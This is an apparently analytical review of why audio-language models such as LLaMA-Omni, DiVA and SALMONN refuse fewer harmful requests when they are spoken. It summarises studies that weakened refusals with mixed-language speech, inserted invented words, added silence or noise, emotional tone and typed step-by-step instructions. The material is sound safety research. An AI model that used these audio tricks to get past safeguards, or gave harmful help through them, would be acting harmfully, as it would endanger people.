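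Freeze-Omni learns to transcribe speech and to answer it in separate stages. Wang and colleagues first trained the speech encoder as an ordinary speech recogniser. They then connected it to the frozen Qwen2 through a projector and trained the encoder and projector to make Qwen2 write the transcript, with a few trainable tokens as a cue. In the last stage, they froze the encoder and projector, dropped those tokens, and trained a new prompt embedding to make Qwen2 answer spoken questions. The same embedding goes before every question, so this stage is almost the same as the original form of prompt tuning.

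The training that shaped Freeze-Omni's vectors for a harmful recording therefore covered only speech recognition and transcription, not answers. Freeze-Omni still refuses nearly all spoken AdvBench requests, so vectors trained only to convey words can be enough for refusal. The prompt embedding may have helped, because it was trained on answers written by Qwen2, which would probably have refused any harmful questions in that data. Wang and colleagues don't say how many harmful questions the data contained.

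For DeSTA2.5, Lu and colleagues turned the labels of 50 audio datasets into written descriptions. One describes a sad, quiet female voice saying "If not me, then who?" Llama 3.1 8B answered typed prompts about these descriptions, such as a request to describe the clip. They then trained the projector so that Llama would give the same answers from the sound. The training set has about 5 million examples from 7,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds. The projector has 131 million of the whole model's 8.8 billion parameters.

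In Lu and colleagues' own test, DeSTA2.5 refused 98.27% of spoken AdvBench requests, about as many as the pipeline of a speech recogniser and Llama. DeSTA2.5 receives a transcript of the speech, which may account for most of these refusals.

Another of their measurements makes this more plausible. They gave the language model a recording and checked whether its hidden state was closest to the hidden state for the correct label, such as "There is a cat". Accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply only around layer 22. Foo and Lee had already found a large effect on refusal at layer 20. The comparison between these layers is only suggestive, because the labels covered gender, emotion and animal sounds, not the words of a request.

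*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained Llama 3's speech encoder and projector together on transcription and translation. The training data also included 60,000 hours of speech paired with answers that Llama had written to the transcripts, and 25,000 hours of synthetic speech made from Llama's text training data. In Meta's safety test, fewer than 1% of the model's responses to harmless English recordings were toxic, but this doesn't show how often the model refuses a harmful request.

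### LLaMA-Omni differs in more than one way

LLaMA-Omni lost most of its refusals in speech, but this is not clear evidence that the training objective matters. Its training used 200,000 spoken instructions with answers written by Llama 3 70B, so the backbone did not supply its own targets. According to the LLaMA-Omni paper, training also updated the whole language model along with the projector, while the speech encoder stayed frozen. Either the answers or the changed weights could have caused the loss.

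The eight models that Xiang and colleagues trained suggest that neither cause is a complete explanation. Training on spoken instructions changed their language models too, yet seven of them kept nearly all their refusals in speech. Something more specific must have happened in LLaMA-Omni, and it may be the content of the answers used in training. Training on answers that are always helpful would favour compliance in speech while leaving typed refusals intact, as seen in LLaMA-Omni.

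### Changing only the targets

Two groups have varied the projector's training targets while keeping the backbone and the recordings fixed. Neither measured refusals, but their results show how strongly the targets can affect a frozen model's behavior.

Lu and colleagues trained projectors for Llama 3.1 8B on the same 500,000 descriptions and prompts, with answers from four models. They also measured the perplexity of each set of answers, which is lower when the backbone assigns the text a higher probability. The other columns give percentage scores on tests of speech understanding, of hearing combined with general knowledge, and of following instructions about the form of an answer.

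| Model that wrote the answers | Perplexity | Speech understanding | Hearing plus knowledge | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the backbone | 1.61 | 66.10 | 61.25 | 91.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.44 | 67.35 | 89.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.18 | 32.25 | 90.92 |

The dashes mark the model in which the frozen Llama began to respond to audio with repetition and nonsense after four rounds of training the projector on Qwen's answers.

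Lu and colleagues explain this as a conflict between learning to process audio and learning another model's style. A frozen backbone can't adopt the new style, so the projector has to induce it through the input vectors. The results partly support this explanation. When they added LoRA to the backbone, training on Qwen's answers no longer caused a breakdown, but the share of instructions followed dropped to 84.07%. The LoRA weights seem to have absorbed Qwen's style and displaced Llama's own behavior.

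However, perplexity alone can't predict the damage. Llama assigned Gemma's answers a lower probability than Qwen's, yet the model trained on Gemma's answers didn't break down. Answers from the larger Llama gave better results than the backbone's own on two of the three tests in the table. The results depend on both the quality of the answers and the match between the backbone and the model that wrote them.

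Held and colleagues changed the loss instead. The full DiVA scored 55.17% on spoken questions. Training only on the outputs gave 52.55%, and training only on the distance between input embeddings gave 35.43%. The distance-only version often produced incoherent text or headings unrelated to the recording. Both reduced versions scored close to zero on translation.

These results don't show which version would refuse more. The output-only projector might keep nearly all refusals of plain spoken requests, since it was trained to produce Llama's usual reply to the spoken words. It might do worse when the harmful content is split between a recording and a typed instruction, because the model stopped behaving like Llama on such inputs. The distance-only version would probably refuse few requests, but its answers would be too incoherent to give much harmful help.

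### Objective or distance?

DiVA and Ultravox come closest to a natural comparison between the two explanations. Both connect a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama to audio components trained to match its outputs, but only DiVA also trains its audio vectors to be close to the transcript's embeddings. Each model refuses about 98% of spoken AdvBench requests. If refusal required this closeness at the input, Ultravox should refuse less often than DiVA.

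This is only weak evidence for the objective over input distance. The papers and model cards don't give the distance between Ultravox's vectors and text, which could be small even without a loss that rewards closeness. Matching the outputs may also bring the later hidden states close to those for text, and the strong version of the out-of-distribution explanation is about those later states. AdvBench is too easy to reveal a moderate difference between the two models.

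Changing the objective tends to change the distance too, so the two can't be fully separated. Lu and colleagues repeated their label test on the projectors trained with different answers. For animal sounds, the hidden state was closest to the correct label in 65.4% of cases after training on the backbone's own answers, 26.2% with Gemma's answers and 15.2% with Qwen's. Guessing would give 11.1%. The recordings and the architecture were the same, so the differences in how well audio lined up with text inside the model came from the choice of answers alone. A poor objective could therefore cause lost refusals by leaving speech out of distribution.

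Comparing more released models wouldn't settle the question because they also differ in backbone, encoder, amount of training speech and type of projector. The type of projector can matter as much as the loss. When Held and colleagues kept both parts of DiVA's loss but replaced its projector with a simpler network, its score on spoken questions fell from 55.17% to 29.48%, lower than with the distance loss alone.

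Freeze-Omni, DiVA, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 all learned from their backbone's outputs or from answers in its style, and all four refuse nearly every spoken AdvBench request. To show that this training protects refusals, researchers would need a model with a frozen backbone that was trained only on helpful answers from other sources, and that model would have to refuse less often. This would be the most informative case, but none of the released models fits it.

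A version of the two-projector test proposed earlier could supply this case by training both projectors on the same harmless recordings with different targets. Repeating the test with some harmful recordings added would show whether refusals depend on similar training examples or carry over without them. Training would not take long, since Ultravox 0.4's projector took only a few hours. Researchers could start with the versions that Held et al. and Lu et al. have already trained, though the one that collapsed when trained on Qwen's answers would be of little use because it writes nonsense and so can neither refuse nor help.

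## Can misheard words, noise or tone of voice explain the lost refusals?

Mishearing can explain some lost refusals, but it can't easily explain harmful answers, because a model usually has to understand a request to give harmful help with it. Noise and tone of voice can also change how often a model refuses, but the largest of these effects come from models not known to have a frozen backbone.

### What models do instead of refusing

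A model that misunderstands a harmful request may neither refuse it nor give harmful help. Suppose two models each refuse 60 of 100 spoken requests. The first gives harmful answers to the remaining 40, while the second gives 5 harmful answers and 35 irrelevant ones. Both have a refusal rate of 60%, but their attack success rates are 40% and 5%. The first model clearly understood the 40 requests it failed to refuse, but the second may have misunderstood 35 of its 40. The second may therefore look safer than it is, because it might give more harmful answers if the recordings were clearer.

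*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on the 520 AdvBench requests. It identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and used GPT-4o to judge harm. The table gives the rates, in percent, for typed requests and for requests spoken in a neutral tone.

| Model | Not refused, typed | Not refused, spoken | Harmful answers, typed | Harmful answers, spoken |
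|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5 | 2.69 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 6.92 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 | 34.62 | 19.04 | 17.50 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 | 82.69 | 23.65 | 34.23 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 | 79.62 | 48.46 | 72.88 |

SpeechGPT's refusal rate was 26 percentage points lower for spoken requests than for typed ones, but its rate of harmful answers also fell slightly. SALMONN 7B's refusal rate fell by 63 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose by only 11. Misunderstanding could therefore explain much of the loss in both models, and Yang and colleagues had already found that SALMONN often gives irrelevant answers. Misunderstanding is a less complete explanation for SALMONN 13B, whose rate of harmful answers rose by 24 points. DeSTA2.5, the only model in the table known to have a frozen backbone, refused almost as many spoken requests as typed ones.

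### DiVA refuses well but understands long questions poorly

DiVA, whose Llama 3 backbone is frozen, is a good test of whether poor comprehension removes refusals. The table shows the VoiceBench scores that Chen and colleagues report for DiVA and LLaMA-Omni. The last row gives refusal rates, and the others give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Average length in words | DiVA, typed | DiVA, spoken | LLaMA-Omni, typed | LLaMA-Omni, spoken |
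|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSU, multiple choice | 53 | 63.31 | 25.76 | 59.01 | 25.93 |
| OpenBookQA, multiple choice | 44 | 76.70 | 25.49 | 79.34 | 27.47 |
| SD-QA, short factual questions | 7 | 74.50 | 51.72 | 60.40 | 39.24 |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 12 | 99.23 | 98.27 | 98.46 | 11.35 |

On spoken multiple-choice questions, DiVA scores about as well as random guessing among four options. Yet it refuses 98% of spoken harmful requests, so a model can lose much of its comprehension and still refuse reliably.

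One reason may be that a model can recognise a harmful request from a few words. If a model heard each word correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would hear a particular word, such as "bomb", 98% of the time, all 12 words of a typical AdvBench request 78% of the time, and all 53 words of an MMSU question only 34% of the time. Models don't need every word of a question to answer it, but missing one of the options can make them choose wrongly.

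The multiple-choice scores also depend on more than hearing. The scoring program looks for the letter of an answer, so a model can lose marks by ignoring the requested format. When Chen and colleagues tested formatting instructions, DiVA followed all of them in 68.70% of typed prompts and 34.93% of spoken ones. MMSU questions last nearly 24 seconds on average, compared with less than five for AdvBench requests, so a low MMSU score is weak evidence of whether a model can understand one short sentence.

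SD-QA's questions are closer in length to the harmful requests. DiVA keeps about 69% of its typed accuracy when these questions are spoken, and LLaMA-Omni keeps about 65%. Relative to text, the two models understand short spoken questions about equally well, but DiVA refuses nearly all the spoken AdvBench requests and LLaMA-Omni refuses few. So differences in comprehension can't explain most of the difference in refusals. LLaMA-Omni also gave harmful answers to more than half of the spoken requests in Peng and colleagues' tests, so it must have understood at least the main point of those requests.

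Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for VITA-1.0. Its SD-QA score fell from 76.13% to 24.59%, and it seems to have particular trouble with natural recordings. On another set of everyday questions, GPT-4o-mini rated its answers 2.15 out of 5 for recordings people made on their own devices and 3.21 for synthetic versions. DiVA's ratings were 3.54 and 3.64. But VITA-1.0 also gave many harmful answers to clean synthetic speech, so it understood a large share of the requests it failed to refuse.

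### Counting only the requests that a model understood

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the benchmark that Guo and colleagues used, leaves misunderstood requests out of its conditional refusal rate and conditional attack success rate:

$$\text{C-RR} = \frac{\text{understood and refused}}{\text{understood}}, \qquad \text{C-ASR} = \frac{\text{understood and answered harmfully}}{\text{understood}}.$$

If a model misunderstands 20 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 8 of the others, its ordinary attack success rate is 8% and its conditional rate is 10%.

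Aloufi and colleagues applied the same measures to Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio, and added a category for answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. On average, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50.0% of the spoken requests it understood, gave harmless answers to 39.6% and gave harmful answers to 9.9%. The figures for Qwen2-Audio were 46.2%, 41.9% and 11.4%. Both models therefore often responded safely without refusing. On controversial topics, for example, Phi-4-Multimodal refused only 10% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 1%.

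The published percentages also imply that Phi-4-Multimodal understood about 1,340 of the 1,400 spoken requests (96%) and Qwen2-Audio about 1,270 (91%), so misunderstanding was uncommon on this clean synthetic speech. Aloufi and colleagues still report that safety fell by about 22% in Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% in Qwen2-Audio, relative to text, when the requests were spoken.

Their check for understanding uses an AI judge that reads only the question and the answer, and its instructions let it count a refusal as understanding. A model that says "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to every unclear recording could pass. The conditional refusal rate would then include refusals of requests the model hadn't understood.

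In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing understanding separately. They paired spoken harmful requests with short videos filmed from the user's point of view. They recorded each model's answer and also asked it what the user wanted to do, whether this could cause harm, who would be affected and how. The ten models often identified a harm when asked but had helped with the request anyway. However, asking about harm may lead a model to identify a danger that it missed when answering the original request.

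### Mixed languages and invented words

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) made speech harder to follow and measured refusals, off-topic answers and harmful answers separately. They translated 100 harmful requests and 100 related harmless ones into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and created versions that mix two languages in one sentence. A synthetic voice read them to nine models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, Voxtral and GPT-4o. The table gives average percentages for recordings in one language and for mixtures of two languages other than English.

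| Recording | Harmful requests: refused | Harmful requests: off-topic answer | Harmful requests: harmful answer | Harmless requests: answered | Harmless requests: off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54 | 2.00 | 16.39 | 70.9 | 4.6 |
| Two languages, neither English | 69.76 | 9.28 | 20.92 | 55.7 | 16.7 |

Mixing languages clearly made the requests harder to understand, since off-topic answers to harmless requests more than tripled. For harmful requests, refusals fell by 11.8 points, while off-topic answers rose by 7.3 points and harmful answers by 4.5. Misunderstanding could therefore explain about three-fifths of the lost refusals, but not the rest. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that if misunderstanding were the only problem, harmful answers should have become less common.

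This argument has a gap, because a model may understand enough of a request to help with it but miss the word that makes it harmful. If it hears a question about opening a neighbour's lock without a key but misses "neighbour's", it may give instructions that would help a burglar. The judge would count this as a harmful answer even though the model had misheard the request. Off-topic and harmful answers were also hard to tell apart. Two human reviewers disagreed on 24 of 180 answers, and 21 of those disagreements were about this distinction.

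Mixing languages may weaken refusals for reasons unrelated to sound. Ceccatelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which text models also gave more harmful answers to mixed-language requests. Their own study compares kinds of speech, so it doesn't measure how much less often models refuse spoken requests than written ones.

In another test, they inserted invented words around the harmful ones and kept every word of the original request in the recording. When the invented words lengthened the request by half, the average refusal rate across all language versions fell from 76.2% to 63.4%. Off-topic answers and harmful answers each rose by about six percentage points.

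Comparing models also suggests that good comprehension doesn't guarantee refusal. Voxtral solved 72.9% of a set of spoken mathematics problems but gave harmful answers to 48.3% of harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97.9% and gave harmful answers to 4.8%. SALMONN solved only 2.2%. It also refused 61.8% of the harmless requests in one language, so many of its refusals of harmful requests may not result from recognising harm.

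### Silence and noise beside a typed question

In the study that called audio the Achilles' heel of these models, Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with no speech to mishear. They typed each of their 350 harmful questions and added a recording of silence or random noise lasting between 2 and 14 seconds. One kind of noise had the same average and spread as their speech recordings, and the other came from a standard normal distribution. As in their main experiment, they counted a question as a successful attack if any of five answers was harmful.

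Adding sound to the typed question changed Qwen-Audio's attack success rate by up to 32.58 percentage points. The rate without sound was 19.71%, so the largest change must be an increase, to about 52%. Individual answers probably changed less, because an attack counts as successful if just one of five answers is harmful. Even so, the effect is too large to be chance with 350 questions and three repetitions.

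The model's weights and the typed words were the same each time, so the change must come from the added audio vectors and any template markers the software puts around them. Silence also affected Qwen2-Audio but made little difference to the two SALMONN models.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the sound moves the model's internal representation of the question to a region where its safety training is unreliable. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of hidden states averaged over the input. If that average includes the audio positions, adding sound would move the average even if the states for the typed words stayed the same. So the plot doesn't show that sound changed the part of the hidden state that refusal depends on.

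Irrelevant sound affects more than refusals. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added silence, noise or everyday sounds to typed questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. This affected all six models they tested, including DeSTA2.5, which has a frozen backbone. Five seconds of silence changed whether Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered correctly on 10.2% of mathematics problems, but its accuracy stayed at 79.15% because as many answers became right as became wrong. Longer and louder sounds had larger effects.

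The added vectors may have had a particular effect on refusal in Qwen-Audio, although general instability could also explain why some refusals disappear when sound is added. The largest change in Qwen-Audio was a big increase in harmful answers, while the changes in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's mathematics answers cancelled out. However, the two experiments used different models and sampling settings.

Another result from Yang and colleagues suggests that combining typed text with audio is a large part of the problem. When they played harmful questions to Qwen2-Audio without any typed instruction, its attack success rate was 25.43%, slightly above the 20.95% for plain typed questions. Adding a typed sentence that asked for detailed steps raised the rate to 56.67% for the spoken questions, but raised it by less than eight points for the typed ones. Mishearing can't explain the increase for speech, because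 the spoken questions were the same. This supports the earlier suspicion that the instruction caused much of Qwen2-Audio's apparent speech gap.

None of the models in the noise experiment is known to have a frozen backbone. The result still matters for frozen models, because their refusals are guaranteed only when the input is entirely text. For example, the one second of silence that Peng and colleagues added to Freeze-Omni's typed requests could have changed how often it gave harmful answers.

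The noise experiment is evidence that audio vectors can weaken refusal of a request the model receives correctly, which supports the out-of-distribution explanation. But audio training could have the same effect if it made the model more willing to answer whenever sound is present.

### The same words in a different tone of voice

Feng and colleagues tested whether emotion in a speaker's voice affects refusals. They synthesised the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral tone and with anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness at three levels of intensity each, making 8,320 recordings. The words and the speaker's identity stayed the same. At least three people checked each recording and had to agree on its emotion and, except for neutral speech, its intensity.

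Ten models received the recordings with a typed prompt to respond to the speech. No emotion consistently made the models less safe. MiniCPM-o 2.6 varied most, refusing 95.4% of requests spoken in a sad voice and 76.3% of those spoken in an angry one. Qwen2-Audio refused more requests when the voice was angry (97.1%) than when it was neutral (93.1%).

Emotional speech can also be harder to understand, so the tone itself may not cause these differences. MiniCPM-o failed to refuse 23.7% of the angry requests, but only 8.0% of its answers to them were harmful. Many of the other answers may have been irrelevant. It gave harmful answers to 16.9% of intensely angry requests, compared with 3.5% of mildly angry ones. A transcript from MiniCPM-o for each recording would help show whether it recognized the same words in both cases.

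Feng and colleagues conclude that medium emotional intensity is often the most dangerous, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared intensities only for each model's worst emotion, and medium intensity had the highest rate of harmful answers in five of the ten models. Some differences are tiny. For DeSTA2.5, the rates at low and medium intensity correspond to six and seven harmful answers out of 520.

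DeSTA2.5's refusal rate ranged only from 96.0% for happy speech to 98.3% for angry speech. This is weak evidence that tone has little effect on frozen backbones in general, because DeSTA2.5's transcript preserves the words but not the tone. DiVA, Ultravox or Freeze-Omni would test this better because they work without a transcript. If their refusals changed with the speaker's emotion while they could still repeat the words accurately, misheard words would be an unlikely cause.
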